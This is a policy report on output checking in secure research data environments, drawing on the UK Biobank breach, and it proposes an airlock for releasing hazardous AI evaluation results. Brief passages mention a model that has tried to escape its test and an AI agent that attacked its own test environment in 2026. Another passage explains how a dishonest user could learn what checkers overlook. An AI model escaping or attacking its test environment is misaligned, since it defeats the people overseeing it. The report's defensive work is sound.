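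However, rules can pass a risky result or block a safe one. Alves and Ritchie describe a hypothetical table showing that 90% of 20 men with diabetes lack a certain genetic marker. The table meets a minimum count of five, but a reader can work out that two of the men have the marker. The same minimum would block a table showing that two hospitals in a region own a particular scanner, even if both hospitals advertise it.

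Raising the minimum catches more risky results but blocks more harmless ones. Writing a more detailed rule doesn't help much. Alves and Ritchie describe a clear 17-word rule that grew to 47 words, needed a specialist to interpret it and was still easy for a researcher to challenge.

Principles-based enclaves avoid some of this trade-off by setting a strict minimum cell count, often 10, and letting researchers ask for exceptions. The researcher has to show that the result is safe and matters to the research, and that they rarely make such requests. The last condition discourages researchers from disputing every small cell. A researcher who wants to publish a count of four might argue that the survey covered the whole country and that nobody could know who took part. The checker might accept this, suggest merging two rows, or refuse because the subject is too sensitive.

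This approach needs trained checkers and cooperative researchers. It is also less predictable, since two checkers may disagree about the same exception. Green and colleagues warn that checkers may restrict results too much, which irritates researchers and reduces the public benefit of their work. Checkers are more likely to get into trouble for releasing a risky table than for refusing a harmless one.

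According to Alves and Ritchie, almost every enclave that claims to follow fixed rules makes informal exceptions. They consider this worse than openly allowing exceptions, because researchers can't tell what the enclave will allow and staff hired to apply simple rules have to decide difficult cases.

A 2016 survey of 12 enclaves found them evenly split between the two approaches. By 2020 most European enclaves claimed to be principles-based, with France an exception. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for practitioners, reports that all the major British enclaves for social science and public health are now principles-based, but those in Northern Ireland aren't. The Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) tells researchers using Northern Irish health data to follow its general rules at all times. Staff reject any result that breaks the disclosure rules or is hard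 to understand.

Principles seem better suited than fixed rules to research, where results vary widely. But the evidence is limited, and much of it comes from people who developed or teach the principles-based approach. Alves and Ritchie acknowledge that the only peer-reviewed comparison came from its supporters. They also found efficient enclaves using each approach, so fixed rules may work well for an enclave with simple, repetitive results.

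### Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens

Negotiating every result would take far too long. Alves and Ritchie therefore sort results into four types, using terms from factory management.

| Type | Share of results | Example | Who should handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | A small table with counts above the minimum | Software or a junior checker |
| Repeater | 10–20% | A scatter plot, or a table with a count below the minimum | A checker who understands the data |
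| Stranger | 1–2% | A statistic with no existing guidance | A statistical expert |
| Alien | No estimate | Individual records, interview quotations or video | Managers, who decide whether the enclave should release such things at all |

The expert who handles a stranger also writes guidance for checking later results of the same kind, so each kind should be a stranger only once. For example, the first time a team sees a heat map, the expert may decide to treat later ones as runners. Later box-and-whisker plots would be repeaters because they can show extreme values.

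Researchers can also reduce the checkers' work. ONS teaches them that routine outputs ("runners") clear faster, and that they should discuss unusual ones ("strangers") with the checkers before producing them. Some enclaves have used charges for the same purpose. The Dutch enclave charged by volume, but a result was free if staff could check it in under half an hour.

Green and colleagues suggest that researchers could sort their own requests, though they knew of no enclave that required this in 2024. Self-sorting would save time, but it would also let researchers influence how closely their work is examined. An enclave that tried it would need to check a random sample of the requests that researchers labelled as runners.

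Sorting requests matters because a few difficult ones can take up much of a team's time. OpenSAFELY timed 75 reviews in late 2022. About 95% took less than 30 minutes, but those lasting between 30 and 40 minutes accounted for just over 30% of all the time spent, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023).

### What the SACRO software checks

*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes manual checking as a major bottleneck in research on confidential data. Their project produced free software that handles many of the routine outputs. A researcher types "acro" before a familiar command, and the software runs the analysis and tests the result at the same time.

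By default, SACRO requires at least 10 people in each cell and applies both dominance rules to totals. For a regression, it requires at least 10 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. A model that estimates 45 quantities from 50 people would fail because it has only about 5, and its results could come close to describing each person individually. Each enclave can change these limits.

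The software has one clear advantage over a human checker because it runs while the data are open. Green, Ritchie and Smith point out that dominance is almost impossible to see in a finished table, since a total doesn't show how much came from the largest firm. SACRO can calculate that share directly. It can also remove risky cells if the researcher or the enclave chooses.

A researcher who still wants to release a result that failed an automatic check has to give a reason. In the demonstration by Preen and colleagues, the reason is "Trust me, I'm a professor!" SACRO records this reason without rejecting it, and a human checker has to decide whether it is good enough. The checker sees the table with the failed cells in red, the researcher's comments and sometimes the code behind the result. Results that SACRO can't test, such as an unfamiliar type of graph, go to the checker without an automatic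 assessment.

SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) recommends that enclaves use software to grade results green, amber or red, but still have at least one person check every result, even the green ones. An enclave may decide to use one checker instead of two. Human checks are still needed, according to the statement, because results can be complex and their risk often depends on context. For example, SACRO's default settings treat every zero as risky, including zeros that any reader would expect.

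The project also consulted members of the public, who worried that checkers would concentrate less on a result the software had already marked green. This concern is reasonable because a second check adds little if it only repeats the first. Green and colleagues recommend in their guide that two people check in sequence, but they see a similar risk there, since the second person may rely too much on the first.

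Differencing is another obstacle to full automation. If an enclave has already released 2,000 results, checking a new one against each of them takes 2,000 comparisons, but checking it against every pair takes about two million, and against every group of three about 1.3 billion. Green, Ritchie and Smith conclude that nobody can solve this problem completely, partly because future releases also matter. Enclaves instead compare each new result with a manageable set, such as the same researcher's recent results.

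OpenSAFELY and four Scottish enclaves tested whether SACRO would run on their systems and suggested improvements. Staff also acted as researchers, using public datasets. Preen and colleagues report no figures from these trials for time saved or errors caught, so their account shows that the tool is usable but not how much it helps. The consensus statement calls for robust testing before enclaves adopt such software. *Quantitative Data* reports that all the UK's secure facilities for social science plan to adopt SACRO.

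SACRO applies fixed rules that a person can read, and it does not use AI. *ReLEAF* (2026) describes a prototype data-sharing system in which an AI model reviews results. The model can approve a result, reject it or answer "unsure". The "unsure" answer is useful only if the model gives it in cases where its decision would probably be wrong. The prototype left out some standard protections, including the removal of small counts, so it does not test whether AI can do a checker's full job.

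### Workload, refusals and mistakes

OpenSAFELY received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and the monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. Half of the requests contained five files or fewer. The team answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. These figures measure the time to a first answer, so a researcher who had to make changes waited longer. According to the consensus statement, clearing a result can take ten days at some facilities.

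Green and colleagues warn against promising a long response time just to be safe, because the work tends to expand to fill the time available. They recommend setting the target close to the longest time that ordinary requests need, and sending a holding reply for the rare difficult ones.

Checking doesn't require many staff. Around 2010, ONS handled about 2,000 requests a year with five checkers, who each spent one day a week on the task. According to Alves and Ritchie, the checkers reported spending two to three hours of that day on it, which comes to 15 to 25 minutes a request. ONS also had a target of half an hour a day for about ten requests, and staff reportedly met it most of the time. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, even though this is one of the best-documented enclaves.

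ONS staff believed that they refused about 5% of requests to release outputs, but they kept no count. A low rate could mean that researchers had learned the rules well or that checkers were too lenient.

Checkers appear to agree with one another fairly well. ONS employed around 20 checkers over seven years, and periodic reviews found only slight differences between them. On one occasion, five checkers independently gave the same opinion of the same result. Agreement was also generally good among readers who applied a privacy checklist to 566 statistical results in 100 published health papers. They flagged 128 results as possible concerns, mostly because of small counts, but found no substantial privacy problem in any of them after considering the context. This suggests that strict rules raise many false alarms, at least for results already prepared for publication.

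There appears to be no good measure of how often checkers approve results they should have stopped. Agreement between checkers is not a reliable guide, since two people with the same training may overlook the same thing. A lack of complaints isn't either, because someone who recognises a neighbour in a published table has little reason to tell the enclave. The consensus statement urges enclaves to monitor errors by both people and software, and Green and colleagues suggest recording, among other figures, how many results one checker missed and another caught.

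An enclave where two checkers work independently could use its own records to make a rough estimate of how many risky results both checkers miss. Suppose one checker stops 20 risky results, the other stops 25, and 10 results appear on both lists. The second checker caught half of the first checker's 20, and if it catches half of all risky results, there were 50 in total. Together the checkers found 35, so they missed about 15. The true number would probably be higher, because results that are hard to spot tend to get past both checkers. The enclave could measure misses more directly by planting invented results with known faults among the real requests.

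### Users who try to deceive the checker

Output checking depends heavily on researchers being honest. Green and colleagues explicitly assume that researchers don't falsify results to extract data, don't hide information in files, and tell the truth when they ask for an exception. They consider all three assumptions reasonable for enclaves and see good evidence for them.

Checkers would have trouble catching someone who wanted to deceive them. They see only the finished result and the researcher's description, and may spend less than 10 minutes on both. A file can also contain data it doesn't display, such as a hidden column in a spreadsheet. Accepting only a few simple file types makes hiding data harder, but a determined person could still disguise it as ordinary numbers. Enclaves mostly rely on vetting and penalties for misconduct to manage this risk.

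Negotiation would also help a dishonest user. A good checker explains why a result failed so that the researcher won't repeat the mistake. Green and colleagues accept that some researchers will make only the smallest change that gets a result through, which is fine if the result is then safe. Someone trying to smuggle data out could use the same explanations to learn what checkers overlook. Enclave staff who suspected this would need to limit resubmissions and shorten their explanations, which would make checking less useful to everyone else.

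Principles-based checking puts the main responsibility on a file's author, who knows the result best. In an AI test, the author may be a model that has tried to escape, and a model can't take responsibility. A member of staff would have to request the file's release instead, and could vouch only for the parts they had read and understood.

### Text, models and code

Most checking rules cover tables, graphs and statistical models. Green and colleagues found few guidelines and little training for checking interviews and other free text, and they advise enclaves that accept such material to write their own guidelines. Alves and Ritchie class quotations as "aliens". A checker can't count how many people a sentence represents, and a single unusual detail may identify the speaker.

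Machine-learning models are not much easier to check. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) cites interviews at twenty secure environments, which found no guidelines, mature processes or tools for assessing these models. Researchers have since developed some tests, but Green and colleagues note that experts agree only about the clearly safe and clearly unsafe cases. Most models fall in between, where the risk also depends on who will use the model and how many times they can query it.

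Enclaves check code less strictly than results. Green and colleagues consider one checker enough for code, compared with two for statistics, because code usually contains only instructions for an analysis. They ask researchers to keep code and results in separate files, because a mixed file may include figures that nobody meant to release. At an AI test facility, the code may be the most dangerous part of the file. Checkers there would have to work out what a program does when it runs, which can be difficult even for an expert.

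Transcripts would also add to the work of checking. An ordinary enclave that receives 2,000 requests a year might expect 20 to 40 of them to be strangers. If all 2,000 were transcripts that each took an expert two hours, checking them would take 4,000 hours, the full working year of two or three specialists. A facility could keep the work manageable by releasing scores in a fixed format, which software could check much as it checks runners, and accepting requests for transcripts only when the question can't be answered from the scores.

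## How research data environments have been breached

Output checking is meant to stop researchers from taking confidential records out with their results. UK Biobank, the charity that holds health data on half a million British volunteers, ran a research platform without it. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese website offered some of the volunteers' records for sale. In June, UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's report on the breach, which is much more detailed than most organisations' accounts of their failures.

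Some well-known privacy failures did not involve an enclave. If an agency puts a file on a public website and a reader recognises someone in it, the mistake was releasing the file. In an enclave breach, data leave a place that was supposed to hold them. A facility that tests AI could fail either way, by publishing a transcript that looked safe or by leaking one known to be dangerous.

### From downloads to a platform

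UK Biobank, a charity, opened its data to researchers in 2012 and for the next 12 years let them download copies with names, addresses and NHS numbers removed. Each institution signed a contract to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the project ended, usually after three years. By mid-2024 UK Biobank had supplied copies to more than 4,000 projects.

The committee defends this as normal practice for 2012, before today's cloud platforms existed. But the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had by then been running an enclave for about a decade. According to *Trust without safeguards*, UK Biobank has long been an outlier, because Britain's other data services recognised more than 20 years ago that researchers are not experts in disclosure risk and that someone else should review their outputs.

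In 2021 the charity opened its Research Analysis Platform to all approved researchers, mainly because whole-genome sequences were too large to send out. Other data remained downloadable until mid-2024, when the platform became the default. Researchers on about 3,000 existing projects kept their copies. Some researchers, particularly those who work with medical images, received exemptions because the platform lacked the tools they needed.

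### How altered copies escaped the block

From August 2024, the platform marked all files supplied by UK Biobank as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made, since they needed tables and graphs for their papers. But if someone altered a table of participants and saved it as a new file, the platform treated the new file as a result and allowed the download.

The rules forbade this, and researchers had to complete training before they could use the platform. Nobody checked files before they left the platform. The company that ran it looked for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened.

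UK Biobank adopted the Five Safes, but it checked for "safe outputs" by reviewing researchers' publications, which don't show what else the researchers downloaded. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, a response from medConfidential, a group that campaigns on the confidentiality of patients' records, points out that the usual definition requires outputs to be screened before release.

In 2025 the charity agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would not go on the platform until a check was in place. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it set out to buy an automated system.

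That estimate is plausible. ONS once handled about 2,000 requests a year for each full-time post. At that pace, 80 staff could handle 160,000 requests a year, or between five and six for each of the 28,582 researchers UK Biobank emailed when it closed the platform. But UK Biobank could have limited downloads to the number a small team could check, as it now plans to do.

### The April listings

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank by email that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download free. Three appeared to offer individual participants' records, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000.

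UK Biobank traced the data by comparing sellers' samples with its records of what it had given each project. One listing led to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. Another led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes people modified the data before exporting them in all three cases.

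The remaining listing included a screenshot that showed identifiers UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital's lead researcher then examined the dataset on offer, which matched a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. When the committee reported in June, nobody had established how the screenshot and the dataset ended up in the same listing.

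Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments intervened. The committee believes that nobody bought the data, but acknowledges that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little independently. A contractor working for UK Biobank did obtain an extract of participants' records from one of the listings, so at least one seller was able to supply data.

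An independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that the charity might never have known about the sales without the tip-off. The charity was paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, and had other controls meant to detect exposed data, but none of them raised an alert. A test facility should therefore make it easy for outsiders to report a suspected leak, and have someone ready to act on their reports.

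medConfidential considers the review neither comprehensive nor forensic. The committee's interviews, with seven executives and two participants, all took place on one day, and UK Biobank's own general counsel served as its secretary. The review also left out Yale University, which a minister had told Parliament had broken the rules. medConfidential's *Biobank’s (April) Breach in Context* adds that the charity's public list of projects shows no obvious sign of any sanction against Yale. These are reasonable objections to the review's scope, though its account of the missing output check is frank.

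### Closure and reopening

On 23 April, UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone at the government's request, which ended analyses still running. It also announced daily monitoring of exported files, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. Researchers were told to expect access again in early May.

 

That date proved too optimistic, and the charity then planned a phased reopening from September. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Rory Collins, the charity's chief executive, told researchers that they would not be able to download results at first. He promised a manual output check with limited capacity later in 2026 and an automated one by early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for access: outside experts have to confirm that the platform is secure, the bodies that supply health records have to approve, and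 each institution has to be up to date with its training, annual reports and data deletion.

The platform was still closed in mid-September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had found that the platform met the requirements, but the government and the health-data bodies had yet to give their approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice dated 26 November, describes the dataset as reopening and invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening". By early December, more than seven months after the closure, UK Biobank had apparently not announced that ordinary access had resumed.

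The closure delayed theses, conference papers and funded projects, including those of researchers who had followed the rules. By 22 May, only 276 of the about 425,000 volunteers whom the charity could contact had asked to withdraw from the study. Many were unhappy to have heard about the breach from the news. The charity sent its last batch of letters on 7 May, two weeks after the minister's statement.

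### Data posted with computer code

Other researchers had been exposing UK Biobank data by accident for years before the sale listings appeared. Journals often require scientists to publish the code behind their results, and many put it on public sites such as GitHub. Some uploaded participants' data along with it. This can easily happen when a data file is in the same folder as the code, or when a saved document displays rows from the table being analysed.

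*A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026) reports that UK Biobank first found such a posting in 2022 and found more as journals asked for code more often. Collins attributes the postings to a small proportion of the more than 20,000 approved scientists. UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, a tool that researchers must use to check their code, and daily automated searches of the sites.

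Neither Collins's message nor the committee's report gives the number of postings or takedown notices. medConfidential puts the total at more than 500 incidents and says that UK Biobank has admitted them separately. This counts postings, not people, and one posting could contain a few rows or a large table.

Taking down data posted online may not remove every copy. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project, so a file deleted from the current version can remain in the history. Other users may have copied the project, and archives such as Software Heritage collect public code automatically. UK Biobank also had to get data removed from a code archive.

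The committee's main remedy is for researchers to hold fewer copies of the data. If the data exist only on the platform, a researcher who uploads code from an office computer has no data there to upload by mistake. AI evaluators, who often publish the code for their tests, can similarly keep transcripts on a separate system so that a careless upload of the code can't include them.

### How easily someone could recognise a participant

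UK Biobank considers the risk of re-identification low. It knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a participant from its data without that participant's cooperation. An intruder would need matching information from another source, and UK Biobank withholds details such as exact dates of birth and rare occupations.

The Guardian tested this in March by taking some details about a volunteer's health, which she had provided, and matching them to a record. Collins replied that confidentiality had not failed, because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. But friends, relatives and employers often know similar details about a person, and some people post them online.

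Rocher and Morley (2026) argue in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that the charity has played down the exposure and that people in such data are often vulnerable to re-identification. A simple calculation supports them. Grouping half a million people born over 30 years by sex and month of birth gives 720 groups of about 700 people. Suppose that one participant in 10,000 had a particular operation in a particular month. If someone knows that a friend took part and had that operation that month, there is about a 93% chance that the friend's record is the only match in its group.

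The absence of known cases is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because a person who looked up a colleague's diagnosis would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The committee found a lack of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the subject and recommended outside research, including on what newer AI models make possible. Most participants have probably come to no harm, but nobody has measured the risk well enough to call it low with much confidence.

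### Failures elsewhere

In August 2016, Australia's health department published medical billing records for about 10% of the population, or 2.9 million people, on a public website. It had encrypted the identification numbers of patients and doctors. Within weeks, Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne showed they could decrypt the doctors' numbers, and the department took the file down.

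In 2017 the same researchers showed that they could also identify patients without breaking any encryption, by matching the records to publicly known facts such as the dates of operations and births. The department could stop further downloads, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already had. An airlock would not have prevented the release if its checkers had agreed with the department that the file was safe.

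In 2015 Denmark's Statens Serum Institut, a public health institute, posted two unencrypted discs containing health information on more than five million people to Statistics Denmark, a statistical agency. The post office delivered them to a Chinese visa centre in Copenhagen, where an employee opened the envelope before passing it on. Even strong controls at Statistics Denmark could not have protected the discs before they arrived, but encryption would have protected the data.

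Outsiders have attacked statistical agencies too. In January 2020, attackers used a publicly known flaw to get into remote-access servers at the US Census Bureau. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that they had created user accounts, but that the bureau's firewalls had blocked their attempts to keep a connection open before anyone noticed the intrusion. The bureau took more than two weeks to discover the attack and had not kept enough logs to investigate it fully.

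### Statistics Denmark's sanctions

Statistics Denmark checks only a sample of the results that experienced researchers send out, so one of these researchers can release microdata (records about individual people or firms) before anyone notices. The agency relies partly on sanctions to prevent this. It can suspend the person responsible, and the whole institution can lose access after a serious breach. The agency counts prompt reporting of a breach in an institution's favor.

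Punishing an institution gives colleagues and managers a reason to supervise one another. UK Biobank has banned hospitals as well as individuals. But at a large university, hundreds of people could lose months of work because of one person's breach, even if they have never met that person.

A collective penalty also gives everyone a reason to hide a mistake, so it is important to reduce the penalty for institutions that report their own breaches. Suppose an institution expects a 12-month suspension if the agency discovers a breach, but only two months if it reports the breach itself. Reporting is in its interest only if the chance of discovery is above one in six. If the agency checks 10% of files and has no other way to find out, staying silent leads to an average suspension of 1.2 months, so a calculating institution would say nothing. To change that, the agency would need to check more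 files or shorten the suspension for self-reported breaches.

An AI test facility has an even stronger reason to reward people for reporting mistakes quickly. If a grader accidentally emails a working exploit, the facility may be able to have the message deleted before anyone opens it, but only if the grader reports it immediately.

### Sorting the causes

| Case | Where the data were | Main causes |
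|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank listings | Research platform | Rule-breaking insiders, shared accounts, missing output check |
| UK Biobank code postings | Mostly researchers' own copies | Error |
| Microdata sent out in Denmark | Enclave | Error or rule-breaking insider |
| Danish discs | In the post | Error, missing encryption |
| US Census Bureau | Agency's servers | Outside attack, unrepaired flaw |
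| Australian billing records | Public website | Error in judging the file safe |

The UK Biobank listings had several causes. The committee describes the sale as a serious breach of contract by researchers and their institutions. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, point out that UK Biobank relied more on contracts than on technical controls, whereas most secure environments for health data check outputs before release. They add that Britain has around 100 such environments but no mandatory standard for them, so each institution chooses its own basic protections.

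These explanations can be compared by how much harm each change would have prevented. Stopping people from using colleagues' accounts would have blocked two of the three sellers, as far as anyone knows, but a registered researcher could still have exported the same data. An output check could have caught all three. A determined seller could still disguise records as results, though, so the committee is too confident in expecting that such a breach "should no longer be possible" once a check is in place.

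The table can't show which causes are most common, because it includes only breaches that someone noticed and made public, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. Anyone can search GitHub for exposed data, but a private sale leaves little trace. Suppose investigators find half of all accidental postings and one in 20 thefts. Ten known postings and one known theft would then imply about 20 of each.

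The same bias makes it hard to compare organisations. An enclave with good logs and a policy of openness will report more breaches than one that doesn't check for them. Nobody has a reliable count of how many researchers used each system either, so breach rates for enclaves and downloads can't be calculated and compared. Some reports are never confirmed. In 2024, for example, a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data, according to the BMJ's text of *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

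AI agents are another kind of insider, and in 2026 one attacked its own test environment. None of the research-data cases in the table involved a similar attack, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks will happen.

### Keeping control of copies

UK Biobank's block failed because it protected particular files and not the information in them. A test facility could easily repeat this mistake. If it labels a transcript as hazardous, the label also needs to cover translations, summaries, graders' notes and exploits rewritten in another programming language. Software that recognises only exact copies would miss all of these.

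Labeling the workspace is safer. Once someone opens a hazardous transcript there, every new file in the workspace gets the same label until a checker lowers it. This creates extra work, because even a harmless graph of scores would need checking. Staff can avoid much of this work by preparing graphs in a separate workspace that receives only scores.

UK Biobank's ability to trace leaked samples is worth copying, though labels don't stop someone from photographing a screen. In two of its three investigations, a seller's screenshot was enough to identify a project. A facility could vary the layout or wording of each reader's copy of a document, without changing its meaning, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. A careful thief could remove these marks by retyping or paraphrasing the text. Tracing also works only after a leak, although readers who know about it may be less tempted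 to leak.

Contracts are similarly limited, because they can't ensure that every copy of the data is deleted. UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download its data before the change in 2024, and about 700 of them have failed to confirm that they deleted data after their contracts ended. Many of them may have deleted the data but forgotten to confirm it. UK Biobank can audit them under the contract, but an audit can't prove that nobody kept a copy on a memory stick. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* notes the long-standing criticism that there is little effective oversight of copies once data leave a controlled environment.

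Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that custodians should keep overseeing data after granting access, and should link technical safeguards such as audit logs to institutions' responsibility for how people use the data. This is much easier when the files stay on the custodian's own system, where the custodian can close an account in minutes, whereas UK Biobank was still trying to get old downloads deleted two years after it changed its policy.

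The remedy for a leaked file depends on its contents. A software maker can repair the flaw that a leaked exploit uses, and the owners of leaked passwords can change them. A leaked pathogen protocol has no equivalent remedy. Companies that sell DNA can watch for suspicious orders, but nobody can withdraw the instructions, so a facility should approve the release of a protocol only if it would accept never getting it back.

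## An airlock for evaluation results

A leaked protocol can't be taken back, so a test facility has to decide who may see a file before the file leaves. Enclaves already have procedures for releasing confidential data, and a facility could adapt most of the steps. No published procedure seems to cover hazardous output from AI tests, so the right-hand column of this table is an untested proposal.

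| Step | Established practice in enclaves | Proposal for hazardous output |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A researcher names the file, its contents and its purpose | A member of staff also names the exact audience |
| Type and size limit | Only a few readable file types, up to a maximum size | Scores leave in a fixed form, and tuned models stay inside |
| Automatic scan | Software looks for malware | Software also looks for hazardous content |
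| Review | Two trained checkers work independently | A subject expert judges the danger, and another checker tries to restore what is missing |
| Earlier releases | Staff look for people whom readers could identify by combining files | Staff look for procedures that readers could complete by combining files |
| Decision, record and appeal | The enclave gives reasons, logs the decision and hears appeals | Outsiders can appeal too, and each refusal has a review date |

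### From request to decision

OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* requires researchers to explain how a file relates to other tables that could make it risky in combination. Genomics England's *What you can and can't export* adds a comparison between the stated use and the file's size and contents. The company, which holds the genomes of NHS patients, treats any use of an exported file other than the stated one as a serious breach and may ban the researcher's whole institution. A test facility should hold recipients to the stated audience as well as the stated purpose, because a transcript may be safe with five vetted virologists but not on their university's shared drive.

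Size limits protect databases better than they protect text. OpenSAFELY releases files of up to 16 megabytes and 5,000 rows, which makes it hard to copy millions of patient records. But 16 megabytes of plain text is roughly 5,000 pages, and a protocol may need only two. Limiting the form of the output works better, because a score table that can contain only task numbers, model names and percentages has no room for a procedure.

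Genomics England refuses binary files, which its staff can't read, but usually approves programming scripts. A test facility can adopt the same ban but should treat every script as a possible exploit. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from exporting models trained on the most hazardous biological data. The same rule suits any model that a facility has tuned to be dangerous.

The scan comes next, and the reviewers receive its result with the file. OpenSAFELY's Airlock software enforces the number of reviews and their independence, so a busy team can't skip one. In a test facility, the subject expert would judge what a reader could do with the file. The other reviewer would see only the redacted version and try to work out what was removed.

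Experts may agree about which files are worse but still disagree about where to set the limit. When three specialists scored the same 50 harmful answers for *FUSE*, their rankings were close, but their average scores were 46, 44 and 36 out of 100. If a facility blocked everything above 40, the outcome of many requests would depend on how strict the expert on duty was. Sending files near the limit to a third expert would reduce this problem.

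Staff need a register of which parts of each procedure they have already released. Suppose a rubric has 14 elements, an earlier file revealed elements 1 to 5, and a new one would reveal 4 to 9. Staff are then deciding whether to release nine elements, even though the new file contains only six. They should compare the new file with earlier releases to every audience, because HDR UK advises enclaves to assume that anything they release could eventually become public. The register prevents the textual equivalent of differencing, but only for releases the facility knows about.

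File names can also help readers combine releases. Genomics England discourages researchers from reusing the same participant codes in several exports, since matching codes let a reader join the files. Run numbers on transcripts could have the same effect. A facility can give each released copy a new random number and keep the list linking new numbers to the originals inside the facility.

Difficult requests at Genomics England go to a six-person committee, and at least two members have to approve. The company explains each rejection and suggests how to fix the file, according to its *How we process your application to import and export data*. It aims to finish its review within seven working days but sometimes needs ten. A test facility could use a similar committee and send appeals to people who took no part in the original decision. The file would stay inside the facility until they had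 decided.

### Three requests from one test

Suppose a facility tests five models on a simulated company network, and one of them finds an unknown flaw in a web server that thousands of real companies use. Staff want to publish the scores, show a redacted transcript to researchers at two universities, and send the server's maker a vulnerability report.

| | Table of scores | Redacted transcript | Vulnerability report |
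|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The public | Named researchers | The maker's security team |
| Main danger | It may point to the flaw | It may teach the attack | It describes the flaw |
| Scan | Confirms the fixed form | Highlights doubtful passages | Flags the file, correctly |
| Review | Two checkers, a few minutes each | Expert and second checker, several hours | Two experts reproduce the flaw |
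| Release | Ordinary publication | On a screen inside the facility | Encrypted, to one recipient |
| Timing | At once, without the server's name | After the maker repairs the flaw | At once |

The vulnerability report is the most dangerous and urgent of these files. It would be useless without a description of the flaw, so the facility has to protect it by limiting who receives it. However, the software's maker may not need a complete exploit. When Claude found a flaw in the Firefox browser, Anthropic had three researchers confirm it before sending the browser's maker, Mozilla, a description and a proposed repair.

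The facility can withhold the transcript until the flaw is repaired. Its readers want to know whether the model worked out the attack or stumbled on it, and the answer will still matter in three months. If the facility released the transcript earlier, an expert might recover the flaw from a clue that the redaction missed.

Even the scores can be hazardous, because attackers could learn where to look from a row labelled with the server's name and the words "new flaw found". The facility can publish the row under a neutral label and add the name later. Staff should consider all requests from a test together, starting with the vulnerability report, because its progress determines when the other files are safe to release.

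### What an automatic scan misses

Suppose a facility scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are hazardous. Its scanner catches 95% of the hazardous files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The scanner misses 5 hazardous files and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of the files it flags are hazardous. A more sensitive setting might catch 99% of hazardous files but wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, which would leave one missed file and 4,995 false alarms.

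The facility can't be sure of the 95% either. If it plants 100 hazardous files and the scanner catches 95, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, which would mean between 2 and 11 missed files instead of 5. The planted files may also be easier to recognise than files that models will write next year.

A scanner built to recognize the usual wording of a protocol could miss the protocol when a model rewords it. DNA companies have already had a similar problem with the software that checks customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern and tested the new sequences on software from four developers. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers updated it, each version still missed a few percent.

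For these reasons, a clean scan should never be enough to release free text. Software can safely approve a score table because it only has to check that every cell contains an entry from a short permitted list, not recognise everything dangerous that a person or a model might write.

### An illustrative staffing estimate

No facility has published workload figures for this kind of review, so every estimate here is an assumption. The half hour for a score table gives two checkers 15 minutes each, which is realistic because the Bennett Institute found that about 55% of OpenSAFELY's reviews took less than 10 minutes. For a transcript, the expert has four hours and the second checker has two.

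| Work | Number a year | Staff hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score tables | 800 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Redacted transcripts | 150 | 6 | 900 |
| Vulnerability reports | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| Files the scanner flags | 1,094 | 0.17 | 182 |
| Total | | | 1,882 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, this is slightly more than one full-time job. One person couldn't do it, though, because each request needs two people, and an expert in viruses can't judge an exploit. The facility would need at least two specialists each in biology, chemistry and computer security, so that someone can cover for absences. With six people, each would spend about a day a week on reviews.

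The number of vulnerability reports could easily be far too low. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws found by its models in 680 software projects. At eight hours each, reviewing them would take about 25 people a full year. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck in disclosing flaws. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without confirming each one. This avoids that bottleneck but moves the work to the software's maker, and a small volunteer project may not have anyone to do it.

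### What a facility can publish

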